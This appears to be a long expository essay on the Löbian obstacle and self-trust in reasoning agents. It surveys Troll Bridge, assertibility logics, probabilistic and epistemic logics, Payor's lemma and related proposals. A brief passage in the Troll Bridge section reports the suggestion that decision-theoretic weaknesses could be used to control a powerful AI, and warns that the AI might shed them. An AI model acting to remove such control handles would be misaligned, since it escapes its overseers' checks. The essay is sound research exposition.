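Demski compares the agent to a follower of evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news about the outcome. In a standard example, a genetic lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke, but smoking itself is harmless. The theory seems to advise against smoking because it would be a sign of the lesion, even though not smoking wouldn't prevent cancer. Similarly, the agent doesn't cross the bridge because crossing would be a sign that its reasoning had gone wrong. Demski has defended evidential decision theory against the usual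 versions of this criticism, but he says those defences don't work for Troll Bridge.

### Whether the problem is too hard

We could also accept that agents will fail at Troll Bridge. The troll has to know the agent's program and respond to the reasons behind its choice, which is uncommon. Casper notes that for any agent whose program others can read, there are situations where it can't do well however it reasons, for example if a powerful being destroys every agent that uses its decision theory. Not every failure of this kind is the decision theory's fault.

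Demski leans toward this view rather than the view that the agent is reasoning correctly. He doesn't claim such cases are common, and he isn't very worried about trolls. He uses outlandish examples because it is hard to tell what a theory recommends in complicated real situations, and simple cases can reveal flaws that would otherwise go unnoticed.

Casper considers both pitfalls subtle enough to go unnoticed in ordinary use, because they do harm only when an agent finds a spurious proof or meets a troll that can read its program. He suggests that people could use these weaknesses to control a powerful AI system, but warns that the system might not keep them.

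Dismissing Troll Bridge as too hard would let us keep the chicken rule, which Demski thinks we can't just drop. Without the rule, spurious proofs would return, and they are much more common than trolls. But the rule was supposed to stop arguments based on Löb's theorem from misleading the agent about its options, and in Troll Bridge another such argument relies on the rule itself. Calling the problem too hard doesn't explain why this happens or give us a way to distinguish a problem that no agent should be expected to solve from one that exposes a flaw in how the agent reasons.

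## The case for changing the rules of belief

Restricting an agent's trust and having it defy certain proofs both leave the rules of proof unchanged. A third response keeps some form of self-trust and gives up something else that Löb's proof needs. The proof uses a self-referential sentence L, ordinary logic, the three derivability conditions and the reflection statement □C → C. It fails if any one of these is removed, although a different proof might reach the same conclusion.

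We cannot drop any of the three conditions for provability in PA, because they are facts about PA. But an agent could rely on something other than what it can prove, such as what it knows or how confident it is, and we can choose the rules for those notions.

### Assertible instead of true

Weaver's *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* adds a new predicate to arithmetic, "is assertible". A sentence is assertible if it has a perfect rational justification, whether or not any particular formal system contains that justification. Let ■A stand for "A is assertible". The main rules are:

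- "A and B" is assertible exactly when both A and B are, and "A or B" exactly when at least one of them is.
- "For every n, A(n)" is assertible exactly when A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on all are.
- If A → B and A are assertible, so is B.
- A → ■A. Weaver calls this capture.

Two familiar principles are missing. One is ■A → A, which Weaver calls release. The other is the law of excluded middle, "A or not A", for sentences that contain ■.

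PA doesn't prove capture, A → □A, in general, as the Gödel sentence showed. Weaver accepts it because he uses intuitionistic logic, in which asserting A amounts to having a proof of it. Anyone who has a proof can recognise it as one, and so can prove that A is assertible. Weaver leaves out release because accepting it means trusting every proof at once, including proofs that rely on release.

To see why both principles have to go, let N be a sentence equivalent to "N is not assertible".

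1. Suppose N. Then N is not assertible. But by capture, N is assertible. This is a contradiction, so we have ¬N.
2. By capture, ¬N is assertible.
3. With release, ■N would imply N. Since we have ¬N, it would follow that N is not assertible. But that is N, so we would have a contradiction.
4. With excluded middle, N would be either assertible or not. If it is, then N and ¬N are both assertible, and so is 0 = 1. If it isn't, then N holds, which contradicts ¬N. The only possibility left is that 0 = 1 is assertible.

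Without release and excluded middle, the argument ends harmlessly at step 2.

Weaver then takes any theory S that includes PA, adds ■ with its rules, and adds one more axiom, that all the axioms so far are assertible. Call the result S■. It proves a single sentence about itself:

For every sentence, if S■ proves it, then it is assertible.

The proof uses the soundness argument that PA couldn't carry out for itself, with "assertible" in place of "true". The extra axiom establishes that the other axioms of S■ are assertible, and capture establishes the same for the extra axiom itself. Modus ponens applied to assertible lines gives another assertible line. By induction, every line of every proof in S■ is assertible. S■ can state this induction because it has a symbol for assertibility, whereas PA had no formula for truth.

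S■ also proves that its own consistency is assertible. If a number g doesn't code a proof of 0 = 1 in S■, S■ can confirm this by calculation. If g does, then S■ is inconsistent and proves everything. So S■ proves "g does not code a proof of 0 = 1" for every g, and it can also prove that it does so. Since whatever S■ proves is assertible, each of these sentences is assertible, and by the rule for "for every", so is the claim that no number codes such a proof. Similarly, PA proves "for every n, PA proves that Fₙ is consistent" but can't remove the words "PA proves that". S■ can't remove the corresponding words either, but it can replace them with "it is assertible that".

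Without release, S■ can't infer that it is consistent from the assertibility of its consistency. If it could, it would prove its own consistency and so, by the second incompleteness theorem, be inconsistent. S■ therefore verifies its own soundness only in a weakened sense. Reasoning from outside the system, Weaver proves that if S is sound and A is a false sentence of arithmetic, then S■ proves none of A, ■A, ■■A, and so on. The consistency of S isn't enough for this result. If S is PA*, which has an axiom stating that PA is inconsistent, then S■ proves that 0 = 1 is provable and therefore that 0 = 1 is assertible.

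The rules also leave open what "assertible" means. As Weaver points out, if S is consistent, we can satisfy all of them by counting every sentence as assertible, so S■ can never prove that any sentence is *not* assertible. The theorem that everything S■ proves is assertible is therefore reassuring only to someone who already accepts the intended meaning of the word.

### Acting on what is assertible

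Suppose a machine may open a valve once it has proved A. Because of Löb's theorem, it cannot act based only on a report that an equally strong assistant has proved A. A simple fix is to let the machine open the valve when it has proved either A or □A, the statement that A is provable.

Weaver gives two cases where the repair isn't enough. In one, the machine needs "for every n, A(n)" but has proved only "for every n, A(n) is provable". In the other, it has proved "either A is true or A is provable", but not which of the two holds. It seems the machine should be able to act in both cases. We can't delete "provable" wherever it occurs, because PA proves "if PA proves that PA is consistent, then PA proves 0 = 1", and deletion would turn this into "if PA is consistent, then 0 = 1".

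His solution is the rule that ■A permits whatever A permits. In the first case, S■ starts with "for every n, A(n) is provable", derives "for every n, A(n) is assertible", and then derives "it is assertible that A(n) holds for every n". In the second, capture turns A into ■A, and the soundness theorem turns □A into ■A, so ■A follows either way. The machine never has to derive A itself.

Letting a second agent act on its own is harder, and Weaver's proposal for it is stranger. He adds symbols κ₁, κ₂, κ₃, … for unspecified numbers, with axioms stating that each is one more than the next. The first agent acts only if it can prove that its action makes "the goal is achieved" assertible κ₁ times over, meaning "it is assertible that it is assertible that …" with κ₁ repetitions. The second agent follows the same rule with κ₂. If the second agent acts, it has proved that its action makes the goal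 assertible κ₂ times over, so the first agent can prove that this claim is assertible. By capture, it is also assertible that the second agent acted. Together, these make it assertible that the goal is assertible κ₂ times over, which is κ₁ layers in total, so the first agent can approve the second.

Every agent in the chain uses the same theory, and the chain never has to end. But ordinary numbers can't keep decreasing forever, so only structures with nonstandard numbers satisfy the axioms about κ. The agents also never prove that they will achieve the goal, only that this is assertible many times over. Weaver calls his system "admittedly nonstandard" and doubts that the problem, as currently posed, has a standard solution.

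### Knowing without knowing that you know

Philosophers, economists and computer scientists often use logics in which KA means that an agent knows A and BA means that it believes A. In *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, Ahrenbach (2024) argues that the most popular of these logics fail for agents that can consider sentences about their own knowledge, such as "if I know this sentence is true, then 1 + 1 = 2".

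The usual logics of knowledge satisfy counterparts of all three derivability conditions. The agent knows every theorem, it knows what follows by modus ponens from what it knows, and if it knows A, it knows that it knows A (positive introspection). So once the logic contains sentences like the one above, Löb's theorem holds for knowledge. Most of these logics also have the axiom KA → A, meaning that whatever the agent knows is true. This gives a reflection statement for every sentence, so by Löb's theorem the agent knows every sentence, including 0 = 1.

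The standard logic of belief assumes that the agent never believes a contradiction, although logics of belief don't assume that beliefs are true. The consistency assumption is equivalent to "if the agent believes 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". By Löb's theorem for belief, the agent believes 0 = 1, just as PA would prove 0 = 1 if it proved its own consistency.

Ahrenbach considers dropping the axiom that knowledge is true, but says this would conflict with the whole history of Western philosophy. He drops introspection instead.

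| Principle | Usual logics | Ahrenbach's logics |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent knows is true | Yes | Yes |
| If it knows A, it knows that it knows A | Yes | No |
| If it doesn't know A, it knows that it doesn't | Often | No |
| It never believes a contradiction | Yes | Yes |
| If it believes A, it believes that it believes A | Yes | No |
| If it doesn't believe A, it believes that it doesn't | Yes | No |
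| It believes A only if it leaves open that it knows A | No | Yes |

The two negative principles must be dropped because, together with the other usual axioms, they imply the positive ones. The principle in the last row is new, and his two logics differ only in how they state it. In one, an agent that believes A doesn't *believe* that it fails to know A, while in the weaker one, it doesn't *know* that it fails to know A. He rejects the stronger principle that an agent believes it knows whatever it believes, because such an agent would be overconfident and because the principle would restore positive introspection.

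Ahrenbach shows that Löb's theorem can't be derived for belief in these logics. But this doesn't show that the logics remain consistent when we add self-referential sentences. For knowledge, they become inconsistent when we add a sentence D that is equivalent to "the agent does not know D".

1. Suppose the agent knows D. Then D is true, so the agent doesn't know D. This is a contradiction, so the agent doesn't know D.
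2. That is what D states, so we have proved D.
3. The agent knows every theorem, so it knows D. This contradicts step 1.

This is the Knower paradox again. It uses only the axiom that knowledge is true and the rule that the agent knows every theorem, not introspection. Ahrenbach keeps both principles, so his logics are inconsistent for the self-reflecting agents he designed them for. A logic of knowledge for such agents has to give up one of these two principles as well.

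Belief fares better. Let E be equivalent to "the agent does not believe E", and suppose there are two situations, with E true in the first and false in the second. In each, the agent wrongly takes the other situation to be the only possibility, so it believes whatever is true in that other situation. In the first, the agent believes that E is false and doesn't believe E, so E is true. In the second, it believes E, so E is false. The agent's beliefs are consistent in both situations, but in the second it believes E and also believes that it doesn't believe E. It can consistently be wrong about its own beliefs in this way because it lacks positive introspection.

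### "I am consistent" as an axiom

Adding the axiom "this theory, including this axiom, is consistent" to PA makes it inconsistent. Willard (2011), in *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results*, studies weaker theories that remain consistent when this axiom is added. He calls a theory self-justifying for a given method of proof if it proves, correctly, that the method never derives a contradiction from the theory's axioms.

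The theories have to be weak in a particular way. PA proves that every number has a successor and that any two numbers have a sum and a product. A weaker theory can still use "x × y = z" as a relation between three numbers without proving that such a z always exists.

How much a theory can prove about its own consistency depends on which of these it assumes and on the method of proof. An ordinary proof may use modus ponens at any point. A semantic tableau is a more restricted kind of proof that breaks a sentence's negation into simpler and simpler parts until every possibility ends in a contradiction. Willard reports these results:

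- Some theories that assume none of the three principles can prove their own consistency for ordinary proofs.
- A theory that assumes that every number has a successor can't do this, provided it has the usual laws of addition and multiplication.
- Some theories that assume successors and sums always exist can prove their own consistency for semantic tableaux.
- Natural theories that also assume that products always exist can't do even that.

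Products matter roughly because joining two coded texts takes multiplication. A theory that can't prove that products always exist may be unable to prove that two proofs can always be joined, which the second derivability condition requires. Tableaux have no modus ponens, so even given tableau proofs of A and of "if A then B", there may be no easy way to get a tableau proof of B.

The lack of modus ponens also explains why Willard makes consistency an axiom instead of trying to prove it. Without that rule, a proof can build only on axioms, not on theorems already proved, so an axiom is more useful than a theorem with the same content. Some of his theories rely on this difference by proving that products always exist instead of assuming it as an axiom. They can still prove their own consistency for another restricted method, named after Jacques Herbrand, but not for tableaux.

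Many of these theories prove everything PA does of the form "every number has property P", where a machine can check P, once we rewrite sums and products as relations. But what they gain is also limited. Consistency is only the reflection statement for 0 = 1, and here it covers only one kind of proof. It is also an axiom, so the theory provides no evidence for it. Willard compares it to an "almost instinctive form of faith". He finds it hard to imagine people thinking without such faith, but agrees that it is less than a full proof. He expects every attempt to get around the second incompleteness theorem to have only limited success.

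### Belief by degrees

All these agents either accept a sentence or don't. An agent that assigns each sentence a probability escapes Löb's proof for a different reason. Suppose "the agent believes A" means that it gives A a probability above 0.9. If it gives both A → B and A a probability of 0.91, it may give B only 0.82, because each premise has a 9% chance of being false and these chances can add up to 18%. The agent then believes A → B and A but not B, so the second derivability condition, which Löb's proof uses twice, fails.

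Löb's theorem would also be implausible for this kind of belief. In *Comparing Payor & Löb* (2025), Demski points out that we can be confident that our beliefs about a claim are accurate without being confident that the claim is true. A good forecaster may be nearly sure that "if I'm confident it will rain tomorrow, it will" and still think rain unlikely. PA, by contrast, can prove "if C is provable, then C" only if it can prove C.

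Self-reference still causes problems when beliefs come in degrees. Let λ be equivalent to "the probability of λ is below 0.5", and suppose an agent always knows its own probabilities exactly. Then it can't consistently give λ any probability. If it gave λ a probability below 0.5, it would be certain of λ and should give it 1. If it gave λ 0.5 or more, it would be certain that λ is false and should give it 0.

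Paul Christiano and colleagues found a way round this in *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013). As Kumar (2023), in *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma*, restates it, any consistent theory has an assignment of probabilities, covering sentences about those same probabilities, that satisfies this principle:

If the probability of A is strictly between a and b, then the sentence "the probability of A is strictly between a and b" has probability 1.

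The word "strictly" prevents a contradiction. The probability of λ can't be 0.4, because the agent would then be certain that it was between 0.3 and 0.5, and so certain of λ. It can't be 0.6, because the agent would then be certain that λ is false. But it can be exactly 0.5. The agent knows its own probabilities to within any margin, however small, so it is certain that this one is between 0.49 and 0.51, between 0.4999 and 0.5001, and so on. It can't be certain that the probability is exactly 0.5, because it would then be certain that λ is false.

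This makes the agent wrong about itself, as well as slightly imprecise. In a comment on Kumar's post, Demski considers a sentence equivalent to "the probability of this sentence is below 1". If the agent gave the sentence a probability of 0.9, it would be certain that this probability was between 0.8 and 1. It would then be certain of the sentence, which contradicts the 0.9. The same contradiction follows for any other value below 1, so the probability must be 1. That makes the sentence false, even though the agent is certain of it. Kumar adds that no computer could calculate these probabilities.

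*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm, the Garrabrant inductor, that assigns a probability to every sentence of a formal language and keeps revising these probabilities. In the language of Peano arithmetic, the sentences include claims about twin primes, the results of long calculations and the algorithm's own probabilities. Over time, the algorithm also learns to trust its future beliefs. Roughly, given that it will later assign a sentence a probability of at least 90%, it now assigns that sentence a probability of about 90% or more.

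The algorithm can rely on a later judgement without knowing the reasons for it, which is close to what the agents who wanted to hand over control were missing. But this trust develops only in the long run, and we can't say in advance when the algorithm will have it for a particular question. It also doesn't prevent bad decisions, since Demski reports that an agent using logical induction eventually refuses to cross the Troll Bridge.

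*Formalizing the presumption of independence* suggests another approach, a "heuristic estimator" that might be able to trust itself where a proof system can't. It would use arguments that fall short of proof to produce an estimate, which further arguments could change. It would treat two quantities as independent until an argument showed that they were related. For example, if we treat the primes as scattered at random with their actual frequency, a large even number should be the sum of two primes in very many ways, so Goldbach's conjecture is probably true. Because its estimates would always be open to revision, the estimator could expect them to be good without having to prove it. This is still only a hope, since no existing estimator meets all the paper's requirements.

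Demski and colleagues note that Armstrong's observation about probabilistic agents has a similar limit. It removed a reason why such an agent couldn't trust itself but didn't show that the agent would.

### Treating a proof as 99.9% reliable

If uncertainty stops Löb's proof, one possible fix is to have an ordinary agent give A a probability of 99.9% instead of 100% whenever it finds a proof of A.

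This blocks the argument in the probabilistic version of Troll Bridge, which needed the agent to become certain of D, the sentence "if the agent crosses, the payoff is −10", as soon as PA proved it. An agent that gives D a probability of only 99.9% leaves a 0.1% chance that it crosses safely. If it also thinks there is only a 0.1% chance that it will cross at all, then it believes that any crossing would be safe, and it expects to gain 10 if it crosses. It could therefore cross for a good reason even if PA had proved D, so we can't conclude that the troll would blow up the bridge, and Löb's theorem no longer gives us D.

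Demski thinks this works for the wrong reason. An agent that gives a proved sentence a probability of 99.9% would sell a ticket that pays $1 if the sentence is true for 99.95 cents, and lose money on every such sale. By the usual standards for rational belief, the agent should raise its probability to 100%, since this stops the losses at no cost. But then the argument for D works again, and the agent refuses to cross. Under every rule about belief that we have, the agent should be certain of what it has proved, and the only reason to stop short is that we dislike the resulting decision. Demski would find the idea more interesting if someone could explain why an agent should be less than certain in this case, and he looks for solutions that work even when the agent is certain of everything it has proved.

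One reply is that real agents have reason for doubt. A proof checker can have bugs, and a hardware fault can stop even an agent that tries to follow its proofs strictly from doing so. These are good reasons not to be certain, but they don't guarantee the right kind of doubt. Like the agent that expected to go right only if a cosmic ray hit it, the agent at the bridge may think it would cross only because of a malfunction, in which case its doubt gives it another reason to expect disaster.

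### Payor's lemma

Weakening the rules of belief also removes some useful results. Löb's theorem can help agents cooperate. If several agents arrange that "if it is provable that we all cooperate, then we do" is provable, then by Löb's theorem it is provable that they cooperate, so they do. According to *Comparing Payor & Löb*, this way of cooperating is fragile. Whether an agent cooperates can depend on which of two theories it uses, even if both are almost certainly sound.

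Payor's lemma allows a similar handshake with fewer assumptions. The lemma is that if PA proves □(□x → x) → x, then PA proves x. It became widely known through Andrew Critch's post *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* (2023).

| Line | PA proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x → (□x → x) | Logic |
| 2 | □x → □(□x → x) | Line 1, necessitation and distribution |
| 3 | □(□x → x) → x | Assumption |
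| 4 | □x → x | Lines 2 and 3, logic |
| 5 | □(□x → x) | Line 4, necessitation |
| 6 | x | Lines 3 and 5, modus ponens |

The proof uses only the first two derivability conditions. It doesn't use □A → □□A or a special sentence supplied by the diagonal lemma.

Critch's *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* (2023) explains the lemma with a group of people. Let x be "everyone in the group cooperates". Then □x → x means that if the group verifies that it will cooperate, it will. Critch calls such a group trustworthy. Trustworthiness isn't trivial, because a verifier can have bugs and a group can misunderstand itself. The assumption in line 3 is that the group cooperates if it verifies that it is trustworthy. By the lemma, the group then cooperates.

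A comment under *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* proves the lemma using possible worlds. Suppose that in each world, an agent believes whatever is true in all the worlds it considers possible, and that the assumption in line 3 holds in every world. If x were false in some world, the agent there wouldn't believe □x → x. So it would consider possible a second world in which □x is true and x is false. Since x is false in the second world, by the same reasoning the agent there considers possible a third world in which x is also false. But □x is true in the second world, so x must be true in every world the agent there considers possible, including the third. This is a contradiction, so x is true in every world.

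For provability in PA, the lemma adds nothing to Löb's theorem. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that □(□x → x) is equivalent to □x, so the two results start from equivalent assumptions. The lemma matters for kinds of belief that don't satisfy the conditions for Löb's theorem.

It also means that dropping the third condition doesn't make a reasoner fully safe. If the reasoner accepts "if I believe that my belief in C would be correct, then C is true", it will conclude C. It has no reason to accept this premise when C is "1 + 2 = 5", but it can reasonably do so when C is something it can bring about, such as its own cooperation. In a comment on *Comparing Payor & Löb*, a reader warns that even then, whether it should accept the premise depends on what C is. An agent that causes a disaster because it was predicted is fatalistic, not trustworthy, much like the program that opened the valve because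 of a proof that it would.

### A version for confidence

In *Probabilistic Payor Lemma* (2023), Demski replaces "provable" with "has a probability above c", for a fixed number c between 0 and 1. The argument then relies on two assumptions. If the theory proves A, it also proves that A has probability 1. If it proves A → B, it also proves that B is at least as probable as A.

The second assumption is weaker than distribution because it applies only when the theory proves A → B, not whenever the agent is confident of it. Being confident of both A → B and A guarantees only that B has a probability above 2c − 1, which is lower than c. But the weaker assumption is enough for Payor's proof, which uses distribution only in line 2, where the conditional comes from line 1 and is a theorem of logic. If x is probable, "if x is probable, then x" must be at least as probable, because it follows from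 x. Löb's proof also has to apply distribution to conditionals that aren't theorems, and it fails there because confidence can fall below c.

Demski wasn't satisfied that these assumptions were reasonable. They are consistent, but only in the sense that giving every sentence probability 1 satisfies them. To rule this out, he considered requiring that refuted sentences have probability 0, and adding the usual rule that the probabilities of A and B have the same sum as those of "A and B" and "A or B". He didn't establish whether the resulting system is consistent, since it can describe its own probabilities and so contains sentences like λ.

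Kumar tried to settle this by proving the lemma in Christiano's system, which is known to be consistent. By the lemma, all members of a group cooperate if each has a rule to cooperate once the evidence that the group would act on its own confidence passes that member's threshold. But Kumar's proof assumes that a sentence has probability 1 exactly when the theory proves it. Demski's sentence "the probability of this sentence is below 1" is a counterexample, because it has probability 1 and is neither provable nor true. Kumar later added a note calling the post's framing "somewhat confused", but stood by some of its core intuitions.

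Another commenter asked what happens if the agents only probably cooperate once their thresholds are met. The lemma then shows only that the theory proves a lower bound, possibly quite low, on the probability that everyone cooperates. Demski found this interesting but noted that we learn less from it about what the agents will do. We should expect them to cooperate only if their probability estimates are good.

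In *Comparing Payor & Löb* (November 2025), Demski considered how to turn the lemma into a general way of making decisions. Critch's rule works for a game in which everyone already knows what counts as cooperating. Most decisions aren't like that, so the agent would have to search for the best outcome it could bring about by trusting itself. Demski sketched a version of this search that uses provability, but he hadn't worked out how to do it with probabilities and wasn't sure he was looking in the right direction. In May 2026, LessWrong's *Payor's Lemma* still described a probabilistic generalisation of the lemma as only a possibility.

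## The case that there is no attack, only a limit on proof

The responses so far all change the agent, by changing which theories it trusts, how it treats proofs about its own actions, or what counts as believing. A fourth response is that there was never an attack. Löb's theorem applies only if PA proves the reflection statement □C → C, and if PA is sound, it proves this only when C is true. The Löb sentence is an ordinary sentence of arithmetic, so it adds no premise to PA.

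The examples that look most like hacking fit this description too. If PA is sound, everything it proved about the valve, the $10 bill and the bridge was true. The failures came from programs that do what is predicted of them or treat a true conditional as a guide to what would have happened.

PA's inability to prove its own consistency also matters less than it might seem. An inconsistent theory proves every sentence in its language, including the one that states its own consistency. So, as *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* points out, a theory's proof of its own consistency would be no reason to believe that it is consistent. The proof could reassure us only if we already trusted the theory.

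This is a good reply to anyone who wanted reassurance, but the agent at the dam needed a premise that would let it approve a successor without checking each of the successor's proofs. People seem to have such a premise, since they believe that PA is sound without having proved it in PA. So perhaps an artificial agent could hold the same belief in the same way.

### Trust held outside the theory

One attempt to dissolve the Löbian obstacle starts from the fact that formulas are strings of symbols, which describe the world only under an interpretation. The interpretation might match numerals with numbers, or with the positions of the gates in a dam. Soundness is the claim that whatever the agent proves is true under the interpretation. The formulas don't describe the interpretation itself, so on this view we shouldn't expect soundness to be expressible in the agent's logic, let alone provable.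 The agent believes it without proof, as it must to act on what it proves. This belief covers a proof no matter who found it, so the agent can rely on an equally strong assistant for the same reason that it relies on itself.

Demski asked the proposal's defender what such an agent would do differently. If its belief that PA is sound never affects its decisions, the agent is no better able to hand over control than before. If the belief does affect them, the agent relies on PA plus the claim that PA is sound. That theory is much like T₁ on the ladder, and Löb's theorem applies to it as well. The agent can now trust others that rely only on PA, but not others that share its belief about PA, so it can't trust itself. If the belief is instead "PA together with this very belief is sound", the resulting theory is inconsistent.

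The defender answered that the assistant doesn't need the belief, because it only has to produce valid proofs in PA. Its other opinions could even be inconsistent without doing harm. Demski replied that this is the old solution, in which an agent hands over to an assistant weaker than itself. As at the dam, the assistant can't approve another like itself. If we give it the extra belief so that it can, the first agent can no longer approve the assistant.

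They also disagreed about the word "trust". The defender thought any sensible definition should allow a reasoner to trust itself, and that whether an assistant will act well on its proofs is a separate problem. Demski wanted to know when an agent can leave an important task to another. He later said he had been wrong to insist on a definition that forces the obstacle. But his formal point doesn't depend on the definition. If we can write everything an agent relies on as a consistent theory that includes PA and has mechanically checkable axioms, the agent can't rely on the soundness of that whole theory.

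The obstacle concerns one particular claim, that a successor that acts only on proofs will act safely. It does not come from the lack of a general method for settling every question about every program, so it remains even though programmers prove facts about programs every day. One might still object that real reasoners don't work this way, since people predict their own behaviour reasonably well without proving anything about it.

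The first point has more force, but ordinary judgement may not be reliable enough for an agent that rewrites itself many times. If each change had a one-in-a-million chance of causing a serious error, a billion changes would cause about a thousand. Proof is attractive because it could make that chance much smaller. That is a reason to want a formal account of self-trust, though it doesn't show that a mind needs one.

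### A reasoner who believes in his own consistency

Löb's theorem limits a mind only if the mind is enough like PA. Raymond Smullyan's *Logicians who reason about themselves* (1986) studies reasoners who have beliefs about their own beliefs. His book *Forever Undecided* presents the results as puzzles about an island where every native is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies. Suppose a native says to a visitor, "You will never believe that I'm a knight." The visitor believes the rules of the island and also believes that his own beliefs are consistent. He reasons as follows.

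1. Suppose I come to believe that he is a knight. Then I will also believe what he told me, that I don't believe he is a knight.
2. But I will notice my own belief, so I will believe that I do believe he is a knight. My beliefs will then be inconsistent.
3. My beliefs are consistent, so I will never believe that he is a knight.
4. That is exactly what he told me. So he told the truth, and he is a knight.

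The visitor now believes that the native is a knight. He notices this, yet he still believes from step 3 that he will never believe it. His beliefs have become inconsistent because he believed that they were consistent. Without that belief, he could have concluded only that *if* he is consistent, the native is a knight.

The visitor has to be able to follow the argument, of course. In *Forever Undecided*, Smullyan remarks that a visitor who said "That's interesting" and walked away would be in no danger. The argument requires that the visitor:

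- believes every truth of propositional logic, and believes Y whenever he believes both X and "if X then Y" (Smullyan calls this a reasoner of type 1);
- knows that his beliefs follow this pattern;
- believes that he believes X, whenever he believes X;
- knows this about himself too.

These abilities correspond to the derivability conditions, and the native's remark corresponds to the Gödel sentence, so the puzzle is the second incompleteness theorem with a person in place of PA.

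If a native's remark would make the visitor's beliefs inconsistent, he could still reasonably doubt the island's rule that everyone there is a knight or a knave. That doubt isn't available in PA, because the diagonal lemma proves the equivalence that the visitor only took on trust.

Actual people also lack the abilities on the list. Some truths of propositional logic are too long for anyone to read, and people are often mistaken about what they believe. So the argument doesn't show that a person who believes in their own consistency must be inconsistent. It applies only to someone with excellent logic and complete knowledge of their own beliefs. Ahrenbach's Löb-safe logics are designed to omit some of this self-knowledge.

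### Machines that know their own code

Another kind of self-knowledge causes trouble even outside the puzzles about an island and its natives. If a machine lists every sentence it knows, we can write KA to mean that it knows A. Because K is a new symbol that we attach to sentences, not a formula about code numbers, the diagonal lemma doesn't automatically give us a sentence equivalent to "the machine doesn't know this sentence". Such a sentence would lead to the Knower paradox.

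Suppose that everything the machine knows is true and that the machine knows this, so that it knows KA → A for every A. Suppose it also knows its own code, meaning it knows that program e lists exactly the sentences it knows. "Program e lists A" is a statement of arithmetic, so the diagonal lemma does apply to it and gives a sentence D equivalent to "program e never lists D".

1. The machine reasons that if program e lists D, then it knows D, so D is true.
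2. But if D is true, program e never lists D. Either way, then, program e never lists D.
3. That is what D states. So the machine has proved D, and it knows D.
4. Program e therefore lists D, which makes D false. But everything the machine knows is true, so we have a contradiction.

A truthful machine therefore can't know both its own truthfulness and its own code. *Self-referential theories* proves a version of this for theories. A machine can still have either kind of knowledge without the other. *The Rule of Global Necessitation* (2012) constructs a truthful machine that knows its own code but doesn't know that everything it knows is true. The construction uses Kleene's recursion theorem, which lets a program refer to its own code much as the diagonal lemma lets a sentence refer to itself.

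Timothy Carlson proved in 2000 that a truthful machine can know that it is truthful if it knows less about its code. It can know that, for any property, some program lists exactly the numbers that the machine knows to have that property. The logician William Reinhardt called this the strong mechanistic thesis. The machine can therefore know that it is a machine, but not which one. This was much harder to prove, because Carlson's machines know their own truthfulness without restriction.

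This suggests that a person could be a machine and still trust their own mathematical reasoning, as long as they could not establish which program they run. The philosopher Haim Gaifman, whom Whittle (2017) quotes in *Proving Unprovability*, imagines a mathematician who recognises that his inferences fit a certain formal system and infers that the system is consistent. If the system is consistent, this last inference goes beyond what the system can prove. Gaifman concludes that "self-reflection cannot encompass the whole of our reasoning".

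Whittle thinks conclusions of this kind are too strong. In his view, Gödel's theorem shows only that a theory that meets certain conditions can't prove its own consistency, and we don't have to insist on all of those conditions. If he is right, there may be other ways for a reasoner to describe its own proofs. But for an ordinary theory like PA, Gaifman's mathematician still has to believe something the theory doesn't prove, and some philosophers think this is a problem for the mathematician.

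### Believing more than one's theory supports

Akrasia is acting against one's own judgement about what to do. Belief can fail in a similar way, as when a detective is sure that Lucy stole the jewels but also believes that his evidence doesn't support this. Andersen (2024) extends the idea to logic in *Logical Akrasia*. A person is weakly akratic if they rely on a logical principle that their own theory doesn't endorse, and strongly akratic if their theory rejects it. His main example is a logician who doesn't accept "A or not A" as a general law but uses it to prove results about the logic they do accept.

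Anyone who uses PA to find out what is true relies on its consistency, which PA can't prove if it is consistent. So people who use PA are at least weakly akratic. They can add PA's consistency as an axiom, but then they rely on the consistency of the enlarged theory, and so on forever. Andersen argues that we must either stay agnostic about PA's consistency, which he calls "extremely odd at best", or accept that we are akratic and that no extension of our theory will change that.

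The second option is less bad than it sounds. We can believe that PA is consistent even though PA doesn't prove it, and Andersen agrees that it can be rational to believe some things we can't prove. If PA is sound, we can also add the claim that PA is consistent to PA and get a consistent theory. The logician who rejects "A or not A" can't combine their theory with the logic they rely on in this way. Neither can someone who accepts PA*, which adds to PA the false axiom that PA is inconsistent. That person is strongly akratic because they rely on the consistency of a theory that proves its own inconsistency.

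Andersen's dilemma depends on the ideal that we should believe a logical principle only if our theory proves it. He suggests two ways out. We could deny that the consistency of PA is the kind of logical principle that the ideal covers, or we could give up the ideal because nobody can live up to it. He proposes replacing it with a weaker one, that our commitments should match what our practices of forming beliefs can justify. This seems right, but we still need to say what justifies believing that PA is consistent.

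### Does accepting a theory commit us to its soundness?

According to the implicit commitment thesis, the justification comes from accepting the theory. Anyone who accepts PA is thereby committed to statements that PA can express but can't prove, such as its consistency and its reflection statements. The thesis fits how most people talk, since it would be strange to say, "I accept all the axioms of PA, but I doubt whether what follows from them is true."

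The obvious argument for the thesis infers the truth of PA's theorems from the truth of its axioms. PA can't carry out this argument because it has no truth formula. Brauer notes in *In Defense of the Implicit Commitment Thesis* (2022) that once we add a theory of truth strong enough for the argument, we can prove the reflection statements. They follow from PA and the theory of truth together, so accepting PA alone hasn't committed us to them.

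Brauer argues, without using a theory of truth, that if we are mathematically certain of some axioms, we can also be certain of the reflection statement "if these axioms prove C, then C". A claim is mathematically certain in this sense if we have no mathematical reason to doubt it. The argument assumes that the axioms are described in a way that lets us recognise them as the ones we accept. To doubt the reflection statement, we would need a plausible scenario in which the axioms prove C but C is false. At least one of the axioms would have to be false in that scenario, and we have no reason to think that any of them is.

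Nonstandard structures complicate this argument. If PA doesn't prove C, then C is false in some of these structures even though they contain a nonstandard "proof" of it. Brauer has to say that such a structure isn't a plausible scenario, because the "proof" isn't a real one. Almost everyone would agree, but they would be relying on an understanding of "finite" that PA's axioms don't capture.

If Brauer is right, we can't be certain that any mechanically checkable list of axioms implies exactly what we can be certain of. Suppose we were certain of this about some list. By his argument, we could also be certain that the list is consistent. But the list can't imply its own consistency, so it would leave out something we can be certain of. Like Carlson's machine, a person can trust their own certainties only if they can't be certain which theory generates them.

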